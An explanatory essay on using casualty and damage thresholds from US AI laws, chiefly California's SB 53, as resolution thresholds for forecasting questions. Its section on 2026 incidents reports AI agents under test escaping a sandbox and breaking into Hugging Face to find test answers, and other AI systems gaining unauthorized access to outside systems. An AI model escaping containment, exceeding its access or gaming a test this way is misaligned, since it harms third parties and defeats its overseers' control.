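# Using the casualty and damage figures in AI laws as thresholds for forecasting questions

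## What does it mean to base a forecasting threshold on a law?

Basing a forecasting threshold on a law means using a figure from that law to decide whether the answer to a forecasting question is yes or no. A forecasting question is about a future event. People assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, and someone later settles the question as yes, no or a number. A question about an AI disaster has to state how bad an event must be to count, and some recent American AI laws contain figures that can be used for this. For example, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, concerns incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage.

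Forecasters might be asked, "Will a single incident involving an AI system kill or seriously injure more than 50 people before 1 January 2030?" One may put the probability at 4 percent and another at 20. The question's resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding the answer. Here they would have to state which systems count as AI, how much the system must have contributed to the harm, which injuries are serious, and whose count of the victims to use. The threshold is the number an outcome must reach for the answer to be yes, which in this case is 51 people. If the writer asks the same question every January about the following five years, with the same threshold, the questions form a question series. If the forecast then rises from 4 to 7 percent, readers can attribute the rise to a change in forecasters' views, since the question has stayed the same.

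Metaculus and Manifold are the main platforms for public questions of this kind. On Metaculus, users enter probabilities, and the site combines them into a community forecast and scores users on their accuracy once the outcome is clear. On Manifold, users bet play money on yes or no, and the market price serves as the probability. Metaculus moderators review a question before it opens, whereas anyone can open one on Manifold and its creator normally settles it, so the result of a loosely worded Manifold question can depend on one user's judgment.

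A forecasting question needs a numerical threshold because people disagree about how much harm counts as a "disaster" or "catastrophe". One forecaster may give "an AI disaster by 2030" a 60 percent chance while thinking of a dozen deaths in a pile-up of driverless cars, and another may give it 1 percent while thinking of an engineered pathogen. The average of their answers doesn't forecast any particular event. If something does happen, whoever settles the question must choose the threshold after the fact, and that choice affects other people's scores or play money.

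### The figures in each law

Legislators have not always supplied a number either. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted. The bill would have adjusted the dollar amount for inflation, but it set no number for "mass casualties". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

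Its successor, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), sets numerical thresholds for both casualties and damage. The law's term is "catastrophic risk", and the harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) does one of three things: gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

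New York first used different figures. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, kept the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 or more casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats SB 53's figures and its three routes to harm.

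Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to California's and New York's. The version that went through the legislature, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same two figures and also limits them to a single incident. A second Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026), uses the older New York figures. As Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it, the bill would exempt developers that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally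 or recklessly.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also uses a threshold of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. It was still a bill in late November 2026. By then, one of its two sponsors had outlined revisions but no new text had appeared, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

Under all these texts, an event can reach the threshold by meeting either a casualty test (enough people harmed) or a damage test (enough money lost). The table gives the operative wording of each text.

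| Law or bill | Casualty test | Damage test | Single incident? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million of damage | No; a series of cyberattacks could count | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Yes | In force since 1 January 2026 |
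| RAISE Act, original, New York | Death or serious injury of 100 or more people | At least $1 billion of damages to rights in money or property | No such limit | Signed December 2025; replaced March 2026 |
| RAISE Act, amended, New York | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Yes | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Yes | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 3444, Illinois | Death or serious injury of 100 or more people | At least $1 billion of damages to rights in property | No such limit | Introduced February 2026 |
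| FRONTIER Act, U.S. House | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Yes | Introduced July 2026 |

Suppose that an AI system, acting on its own, attacks a power grid, killing 30 people, seriously injuring 45 and causing $700 million in damage. On size alone, the event passes SB 53's casualty test, which requires at least 51 deaths or serious injuries. It fails both tests in the original RAISE Act but would have passed SB 1047's damage test. If the damage had been $300 million, the event would have passed under SB 1047 only if 75 casualties counted as "mass casualties", and the bill's definition doesn't make clear whether they do.

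Small changes of wording can also change how a question resolves. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* gives the figures as "50+" and "at least $1 billion", and its commentary shortens the first to "50+ deaths". This does little harm in an overview for lawyers, but it would matter in resolution criteria. An incident with exactly 50 casualties meets "50+" but not "more than 50". One with 20 deaths and 40 serious injuries meets the statutory casualty test but falls well short of 50 deaths. A writer who wants to use SB 53's number therefore has to count serious injuries too, and has to decide what a serious injury is, because the act's definitions don't include the term.

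The damage test can be misread in a similar way. A fall in the value of equity does not count as damage or loss under SB 53, as Gluck notes, even though the California Legislature defined property as "tangible or intangible property", which might seem to include shares. Both the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act contain the same exclusion. A large listed company can lose more than $1 billion of market value in a day on bad news, so a forecasting question worded only as "$1 billion in damage" might resolve to yes because a share price fell.

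The same pair of numbers can serve different legal purposes. SB 53 uses them to define the risks that developers must assess and write about. A draft federal bill from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would use them to set the point at which the government could block a model's release or use, according to an October 2026 Politico report relayed in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft is unpublished and this account is second-hand, so the exact wording is uncertain.

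### From a risk to an event

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities will materially contribute to a disaster, not as the disaster itself. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks and regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. A developer can find a catastrophic risk in a model before release, report it and remove it without anyone being harmed. The law also gives no probability above which a risk becomes material.

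A forecasting question has to ask whether something happened by a certain date. "Will a catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it, arise before 2030?" is a poor question about disasters, because a single worrying test result might be enough for a yes. The question writer has to drop the definition's language of foreseeable risk and ask whether the harm itself occurred. The older bills, SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, need less change because they define "critical harm" as the deaths, injuries or losses themselves.

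SB 53 does have a term for events, "critical safety incident", and one of its four branches is harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes. But the term is not a good substitute for the figure, because another branch covers any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. The law also exempts incident reports from public-records requests. The annual summaries that the Office of Emergency Services must produce from 2027 will contain only anonymized and aggregated information, so a forecaster might wait a year for a summary and still be unable to match an entry to an event.

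### Copying the number and copying the definition

A question writer using SB 53 can either copy only the number, more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and write separate rules for what counts as an AI system and as causing the harm, or copy the whole legal definition. The whole definition includes requirements about the model, the developer and the route to harm. It also excludes outputs that are publicly accessible in much the same form from other sources, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

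The two practices can give opposite answers about the same event. If hospital software built on a small AI model miscalculates drug doses and 60 patients die in one incident, a question that uses only the number and an ordinary causal rule would resolve yes. A question that uses the whole definition would resolve no, because the model used too little computing power to count as a frontier model and a dosing error is not one of the definition's three routes. The answers would also differ if a frontier model took part in a lawful federal military operation in which 80 people died, since the deaths would pass the number without meeting the definition.

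Provided that the causal rule in the first question is at least as broad as the legal one, every event that satisfies the definition also satisfies the number, while the reverse does not hold. A consistent forecaster can therefore never give the definition a higher probability than the number:

P(harm that meets the whole definition) ≤ P(AI-related harm above the number)

The gap between the two may be wide, depending on how much AI-related harm forecasters expect from smaller models, ordinary malfunctions and systems under human supervision.

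The full definition is also harder to settle. Developers do not always publish how much computing power they used in training, and a court might spend months deciding whether a model's help was "expert-level" or human oversight was "meaningful". The definition also varies between texts, even when the figures are the same. The FRONTIER Act keeps SB 53's numbers but adds cyber weapons to the first route, and its test is whether the assistance was publicly available rather than whether it was expert-level. Copying the full definition keeps the forecast about the harms the legislature had in mind. Using only the number loses part of that connection, but it produces a question that an ordinary reader of the news has a fair chance of settling.

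A statutory figure is a casualty count or dollar amount taken from a law for use in a forecasting question, without the rest of the law's definition. Using one ties the forecast to an amount of harm that lawmakers have singled out, which should make the forecast more relevant to policy. If several platforms adopt the same figure, their forecasts also become easier to compare. But the cutoff is arbitrary, since an incident with 51 casualties hardly differs from one with 50. Inflation also erodes the dollar amount, so $1 billion represents a smaller real loss every year. Finally, a question with the new threshold is not directly comparable with any older question series that used a different one.

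## How did legislators arrive at these figures?

The California committees that examined SB 1047 and SB 53 discussed the scope of both bills at length without giving a reason for choosing $500 million, $1 billion, 50 casualties or 100 casualties. But the drafting history shows when each figure appeared and what it replaced, which makes some explanations unlikely.

### SB 1047 and the $500 million figure

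The $500 million threshold was already in the version of SB 1047 dated 20 March 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, shows that the bill then used the term "hazardous capabilities" rather than "critical harms" but already had the same three routes to harm: weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crimes. The weapons route then had only a casualty test, and the other two had only a damage test, so an autonomous model that killed 200 people but caused little property damage would probably have counted only under the catch-all for comparably severe threats.

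The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, justified another of its numbers. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which he told the committee was more than any model had used so far. He also said that average performance rises predictably with computing power, and that safety tests of existing models, trained with around 10^25 operations, had shown warning signs about substantially larger ones. The committee noted that President Biden's executive order on AI used the same computing threshold. The committee's only remark about the $500 million figure was that the level of harm required was "substantial".

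By June, all three routes in the bill included a casualty test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), written for a hearing on 18 June, contains amendments adding "mass casualties" beside the $500 million threshold for cyberattacks and for autonomous crimes. The committee explained most of its other amendments under separate headings, but did not explain why it added casualties.

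### From 100 casualties to 50

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group of academics and policy experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the report's recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July, quotes the report extensively, but none of the quoted passages proposes a number of casualties or a dollar loss. They discuss how to decide which models and developers a law should cover, how developers should report incidents and why outside auditors are useful.

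The bill before the committee that day set its thresholds at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The committee wrote that this "high threshold" meant "only the most dire situations are captured". This explains why the casualty figure is high but not why it is 100, since 80 or 300 would also have confined the law to dire situations.

The same document contains the revised bill, in which 50 replaces 100. Before the bill text, the committee described the amendments that Wiener had accepted on transparency, scope, incident reporting, audits and enforcement, and mentioned some further "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments", but it did not mention the change to 50.

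By September the bill included the lower casualty figure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), for the hearing of 11 September, lists about a dozen changes made to the bill since July "to address opposition concerns". The casualty figure isn't among them, but the list covers changes that narrowed the bill, and a lower casualty figure broadens it.

Halving the casualty threshold made the test easier to meet, but another change made it harder. The July text counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", whereas the September text required a single incident. Suppose someone uses a model's help to carry out 12 separate poisonings, with ten victims in each. As one scheme with 120 casualties, this would have passed the July test of more than 100. Under the final text, each poisoning would probably be a separate incident, with far fewer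 than 50 casualties.

| Version | Casualty test | Damage test | What harm can be added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Mass casualties, weapons route only | At least $500 million, other two routes | Not specified |
| SB 1047, June 2024 amendments | Mass casualties, all three routes | At least $500 million, other two routes | For cyberattacks, one incident or several related ones |
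| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53, amendments printed for 16 July 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53, 5 September 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A single incident |

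Like Gluck's comparison, the committee's own synopsis mentioned only deaths when describing the casualty test. It referred to "more than 100 deaths" in July and "more than 50 deaths" in September.

New York's legislators had passed the RAISE Act, with its thresholds of 100 casualties and $1 billion, before the July hearing in Sacramento. The New York and California bills shared numbers and some wording, including the phrase "rights in money or property" in their descriptions of damage. One set of drafters probably borrowed from the other, or both worked from a shared template, but the California committee compared the bills without discussing where the figures came from. In March 2026, New York lowered its casualty threshold from 100 to 50 by adopting California's definition, apparently to bring the two states' laws into line.

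### What the two tests imply about dollars per casualty

If the figures have no stated derivation, one might try to recover one from the figures themselves. Suppose that the legislature regarded the casualty test and the damage test as equally severe. Dividing one by the other then gives a rate of exchange:

$1 billion ÷ 50 casualties = $20 million per casualty

$1 billion ÷ 100 casualties = $10 million per casualty

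The first rate comes from SB 53 as enacted, and the second comes from the July version of SB 53 and the original RAISE Act. SB 1047 has no such rate because it uses the term "mass casualties" without giving a number.

Federal agencies have an official value of a statistical life, which lets us compare the casualty and damage figures. It is the amount people would collectively pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value is $13.7 million, the amount in the US Department of Transportation's guidance for analyses in 2024 prices. At that value, the $1 billion damage figure is equivalent to about 73 deaths, while 50 deaths come to $685 million and 100 deaths to $1.37 billion.

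The gap is wider for serious injuries. The Transportation Department values an injury it classes as "serious" at 10.5 percent of a life, so 50 would come to about $72 million. By this measure, an event that only just passes SB 53's casualty test might represent between a fourteenth and two-thirds of the loss needed to pass the damage test. Forecasters therefore learn rather little about the size of the harm from a yes resolution unless they know which test the event met.

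These figures don't show that California values a casualty at $20 million. Legislators can use two alternative tests without believing that they are equally severe, as long as they think an event that meets either one is bad enough for the law to address. The drafting history is also evidence against such a valuation. In SB 1047, the $500 million figure came first, and the committee added a casualty test months later. In SB 53, legislators lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 but left the dollar amount unchanged, which doubled the implied value per casualty from $10 million to $20 million. A legislature working from a value per casualty would have had to change both numbers or explain why its valuation had doubled.

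Another problem with comparing the rate with the value of a statistical life is that agencies use that value to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost, such as a guardrail that will probably save three unidentified drivers over 20 years. It does not measure how grave a disaster was. Fifty deaths in one afternoon may alarm the public and change policy far more than 50 scattered over a decade, and the legislature may have had this in mind when it required a single incident.

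### The developers' own figures

AI companies have also published figures for the harms they consider most serious, and several are far higher than those in the laws. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities, OpenAI defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, Anthropic gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe.

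If "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, OpenAI's casualty figure is 40 times SB 53's and its damage figure is 200 times as large. That implies $100 million in damage per casualty, five times California's ratio. OpenAI's figures are orders of magnitude, so this ratio is even rougher than those for the laws, but it shows that people who think about AI disasters professionally have not agreed on either the size of the figures or the ratio between them.

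xAI, the developer of the Grok models, came much closer to the legislators. Its draft risk management framework of February 2025 set out heightened safeguards for requests that carried a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Those are the two numbers that SB 53 contained that July, except that xAI counted only deaths. The match could mean that 100 and $1 billion were in general circulation among people working on AI policy in early 2025. It can't show that anyone had derived them.

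A company whose SB 53 framework covered only harms with casualties in the thousands would overlook an accident or attack with 300 casualties, which is well above the law's figure. The gap also matters to question writers, because "severe harm" in OpenAI's sense and "catastrophic risk" in California's can sound like synonyms, but a forecast about one would be badly misleading as a forecast about the other.

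### What critics have objected to

The clearest objection in the committee record came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI and supported SB 1047. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the institute called the $500 million threshold "remarkably high" and asked Wiener to remove it for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes. It argued that a developer testing a model in advance could hardly tell whether an attack would cost $500 million or $50 million, and that a model able to help attack critical infrastructure needs safeguards in either case. It also pointed out that the weapons provision did not count property damage.

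Only part of this criticism applies to forecasting. A developer has to estimate a loss before it happens. Settling a forecasting question is easier because the loss has already occurred, although insurers and governments may take years to agree on a total. The complaint about the level of the threshold does apply. If a capability is alarming at $50 million, a question with a threshold of $500 million or $1 billion will miss events that many people would want a forecast to cover.

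SB 53 doesn't require anyone to supply the missing derivation of the casualty and damage figures. The working group had urged policymakers to create mechanisms "to update specific quantitative values" as the technology changed, and SB 53 follows this advice for the numbers that determine who must comply. Each year from 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to revise the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These definitions include the thresholds of 10^26 operations for a frontier model and $500 million in annual revenue for a large developer. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it, the duty doesn't extend to the definition of catastrophic risk, so the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage can stay the same without anyone having to justify them.

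### Is a publicly negotiated number better than a private choice?

Even an unexplained number in a law has an advantage over one that a question writer made up, because a writer can set the threshold at ten deaths to get an alarming forecast or at 10,000 to get a reassuring one. Readers of a question based on SB 53 know that the writer did not invent the figure of 50 and that elected legislators voted for it in public before the question opened.

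LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists votes of 12 to 1 in committee on 11 September, 59 to 7 in the Assembly on 12 September and 29 to 8 in the Senate on 13 September. There was little opportunity for debate at the end. The bill had returned to committee because of substantial amendments on the Assembly floor, and the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) shows that the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed each side two witnesses with two minutes each. The committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. But the figure of 50 had been in writing since July, before those amendments, so opponents had about eight weeks to object to it.

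The bill's supporters and opponents seem to have focused on provisions other than the casualty and damage figures. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained in a joint letter about the revenue test, the quarterly risk summaries, the whistleblower rules and the $1 million maximum penalty. The letter, as the committee reproduced it, did not object to the figures of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Anthropic, writing in support, paraphrased the definition as "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages" without the figures. The figures probably drew little attention because they made little difference to anyone's obligations. A large developer has to publish a framework and report on its models whether the threshold is 50 or 100 casualties, whereas an audit or a larger fine costs it money. The parties did bargain over what counts as damage, and the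 committee lists the exclusion for falls in the value of equity among the concessions to opponents.

Public negotiation is therefore weak evidence that 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage is a good threshold. The same numbers later appeared in New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, but this adds little evidence because the near-identical wording suggests that legislators copied them rather than reaching the same judgment independently.

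The remaining benefit of using a law's figure is partial protection against the question writer's bias. The writer can still choose between 50 and 100 casualties, or between $500 million and $1 billion, and cite a law or bill for any of them. The writer also decides whether to count injuries and whether to add related incidents together. Most of this freedom disappears if the question names the law and version and keeps the law's unit of counting. An established question series with a threshold of 100 deaths would offer similar protection, because its number also predates the new question and anyone can check it.

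## Does a legal figure make a forecast more useful to policymakers?

The argument that it does has three steps:

1. SB 53 requires developers to assess the risk of harm above 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
2. Regulators who read those assessments, and legislators who oversee the regulators, therefore already think about harm of that size.
3. Officials can set a forecast with the same threshold beside the assessments without having to convert one into the other.

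If a law sets its threshold at 51 casualties, an official given a forecast about 200 deaths would have to guess how much more likely 51 casualties are. A forecast that uses the law's figure avoids that guess, but how much this helps depends on what the law does with the figure.

### Where the figure operates in SB 53

The figure is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, and several duties depend on that definition. The table follows the text of the act in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

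| Duty | How the figure enters | Who can read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Large developers describe how they judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they reduce that risk | The public, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report for each new model | Large developers summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the part outside evaluators played | The public, apart from redactions |
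| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months | Emergency Services staff who need to know |
| Critical safety incident report | Two of the four kinds of incident depend on the definition of catastrophic risk | The Office of Emergency Services, which may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor or federal government |

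A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Loss of control of a model, or unauthorized access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), counts if even one person is killed or hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized counts only above 50 casualties or $1 billion. The remaining kind of incident, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Someone must judge whether harm above the figure has become more likely.

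### Comparing a forecast with a developer's assessment

SB 53 does not require developers to estimate probabilities. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer may set its own capability thresholds, including several tiers. It could conclude that a model can't give a novice expert-level help with a pathogen, without estimating how likely anyone is to cause 51 casualties. An official who had that conclusion and a forecast putting the chance of such an event at 3 percent would still need to work out how the two relate.

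Even a developer that did publish a probability would be describing only its own models, whereas most forecasting questions cover the whole industry. Suppose that five developers each put their own risk of passing the figure at 1 percent a year, and that the risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them passes it is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9 percent

If five developers each estimated a 1 percent chance for themselves, a forecast of 5 percent for the industry would be consistent with all five estimates, despite being five times as high as each. The combined chance would be lower if the same weakness could affect several developers at once.

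Another difficulty is that the act lets only a few state employees see the internal-use summaries, which may contain the most useful assessments because developers often use their strongest models before releasing them. According to CalMatters (2025), incident reports can also go to legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. The people best placed to compare a forecast with a developer's own view therefore work at the Office of Emergency Services. A public forecast could be a useful check for them because most forecasters have no financial interest in the model.

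A familiar figure may also make a forecast easier to understand. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, warned that accurate forecasts are useless if decision makers misinterpret them. But they can still misinterpret a familiar figure. A legislator who knew the casualty test only from the Assembly committee's synopsis, which mentions only deaths, could read a 6 percent forecast for casualties as one for deaths.

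### What happens when an event passes the figure

An event above SB 53's figure obliges the developer to file a report, but it does not automatically lead to an audit, a shutdown or a new rule. Thresholds in some other areas of policy have direct consequences. For example, American states start paying extra weeks of unemployment benefits when unemployment passes certain levels, so a forecast of unemployment helps a budget office plan its spending. A forecast about SB 53's figure gives the probability of a disaster that would be widely reported in the news before the developer's report was due. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) criticizes the law on similar grounds, arguing that if developers report only massive damage or loss of life, the government learns little that it would not have known anyway.

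No official has the job of regularly reconsidering the figure either, because the state's annual review of definitions covers only who is regulated. This weakens the claim that regulators already reason about harm of that size. They have to apply the number, but they can do so without considering whether an event with 50 casualties deserves a different response from one with 20.

A policymaker who weighs the costs and benefits of a rule also needs the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. A forecast for one threshold isn't enough to calculate it. For example, two forecasters might both see a 2 percent chance each year of an AI incident with more than 50 deaths. If one expects any such incident to kill about 60 people, and the other expects 60 deaths in nine cases out of ten and 10,000 in the tenth, the second forecaster's expected loss is much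 higher.

First forecaster: 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 expected deaths a year

Second forecaster: 0.02 × (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10,000) ≈ 21 expected deaths a year

At the Transportation Department's $13.7 million per life, the two forecasters' expected losses come to about $16 million and $289 million a year. A safety rule that cost $100 million a year and halved the risk would save $8 million a year according to the first forecaster and $144 million according to the second. They should therefore give opposite advice about the rule, even though their answers to the forecasting question are identical. An exceedance curve, which gives the probability of a loss at least as large as each possible size, would show the difference.

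Some decisions need less information. A state office deciding whether to rehearse its response to a mass-casualty attack might want only a rough idea of how likely one is, and a forecast using a single threshold would be enough.

### The incidents of 2026

The events of 2026 provide a rough check on whether a forecasting question with the legal figure as its threshold would have matched what policymakers cared about. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated computing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for answers to the cybersecurity test OpenAI had set them.

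Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the company's public models. The company was still checking whether the breach had affected customer data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), from late August, adds that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one and obtained limited private data. Arnold and Llerena describe the result as "limited monetary harm and no physical injury", which is consistent with both companies' accounts. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. Even if that had cost $50 million, which seems high, it would have been a twentieth of SB 53's damage figure.

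The breach also fell short of the much lower one-injury threshold for loss of control, because nobody was hurt. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Wiener told the same outlet that he believed SB 1047 would have covered it. If he is right, it must be because of that bill's other provisions, since the damage was also far below its $500 million threshold.

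KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats OpenAI's test as expressly excluded from the remaining provision, which covers deception. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. They think the bigger obstacle is the requirement that the incident demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

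A series of forecasting questions that used the legal figure as a threshold could have helped on this point. If the forecast chance of harm above that figure by 2030 had risen from 3 percent in early July to 6 percent in August, an official would have had some evidence that the breach revealed a greater risk. Little or no change would have been some evidence that it did not. Neither result would have settled the legal issue, and other AI news that month could also have affected the forecast.

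The year's other incidents seem to have been similar in scale, though the evidence on them is thinner. Mission Local reports that AI systems at Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems, and that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May. It reports no casualties in any of these cases and says SB 53 didn't cover them. An earlier dispute was about compliance rather than harm. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 over its GPT-5.3-Codex model, which OpenAI denied.

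Policymakers responded to the Hugging Face breach although it fell far below the legal figure. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. OpenAI itself asked the state to toughen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). On 4 September, Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois called for an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, 2026, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*). Two weeks later, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists four proposals under consideration, including a "kill switch" for frontier models and a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would cover cases like the breach. None of the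 four would change the figures of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

Newsom also signed two laws on independent AI audits that September, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. These are weaker evidence because legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, before the breach, though the breach may have helped them pass.

A question asking whether any of these incidents would pass SB 53's figures would have stayed at no throughout. An official who waited for a yes would have missed the events that led to the investigation and the executive order. A threshold of ten deaths, or even one, would have had the same problem, because it also measures only completed harm. Someone who wants to anticipate policy should also ask about escapes from a developer's control, whether or not anyone is hurt.

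The test has limits. It uses incidents picked because they moved policy, so it can't show how many equally alarming ones officials ignored. It also includes no incident above the figure, and such an incident might well have had a far larger effect than the breach. Finally, the answer to a question can stay "no" while the forecast changes, and that change may be the more useful signal for an official who has to act before a disaster.

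### What makes a question informative

Researchers have a way of measuring how much the answer to one question would change beliefs about another, which they call the value of information. Let p be the current probability of the outcome that officials ultimately care about, and q the probability that a nearer question resolves yes. Write p₁ for the probability of the ultimate outcome after a yes, and p₀ for its probability after a no. The three beliefs have to be consistent, as *CruxBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models write informative questions, sets out:

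p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

One simple measure of the question's value is the average squared change in belief:

V = q(p₁ − p)² + (1 − q)(p₀ − p)²

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information more generally, as how much a signal reduces expected loss when someone uses it optimally. V is that reduction when the loss is the squared error of a forecast.

Suppose officials see a 10 percent chance of an AI disaster with at least 10,000 deaths by 2050. These numbers are invented to show how the measure works.

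| Nearer question | Chance of yes | Belief after yes | Belief after no | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm above SB 53's figure by 2028 | 3% | 40% | 9.1% | 0.0028 |
| The same, if forecasters think it less likely | 1% | 40% | 9.7% | 0.0009 |
| An AI system breaks into another company uninstructed by 2028 | 40% | 16% | 6% | 0.0024 |

A question about a rare disaster can be as informative as one about a common near miss if the disaster would change people's minds enough. In this example, though, lowering the disaster's probability from 3 to 1 percent removes about two-thirds of the question's value. A no was already so likely that officials would learn almost nothing from it, so nearly all the value comes from the chance of a yes.

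The Forecasting Research Institute, which develops forecasting methods, has tested a way of finding informative questions. For its report *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) about which earlier events would most change their views on AI risk, then turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100 if various events did or did not happen. On average, the new questions resolving in 2030 were nine times as informative as the AI questions with the most engagement on two forecasting platforms. If the two sets were equally informative, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 40.

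The result suggests that question writers do better by starting from what would change someone's mind than by choosing what is popular. It doesn't show that a statutory figure is a poor choice, since the researchers didn't compare legal thresholds with others. Eight people's guesses about their own future beliefs are also a small basis for a general rule. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a set of public questions based on the study, includes the four most informative indicators. One of them combines an AI catastrophe with an inadequate response to it, so the forecast depends on what policymakers do as well as on the size of the harm.

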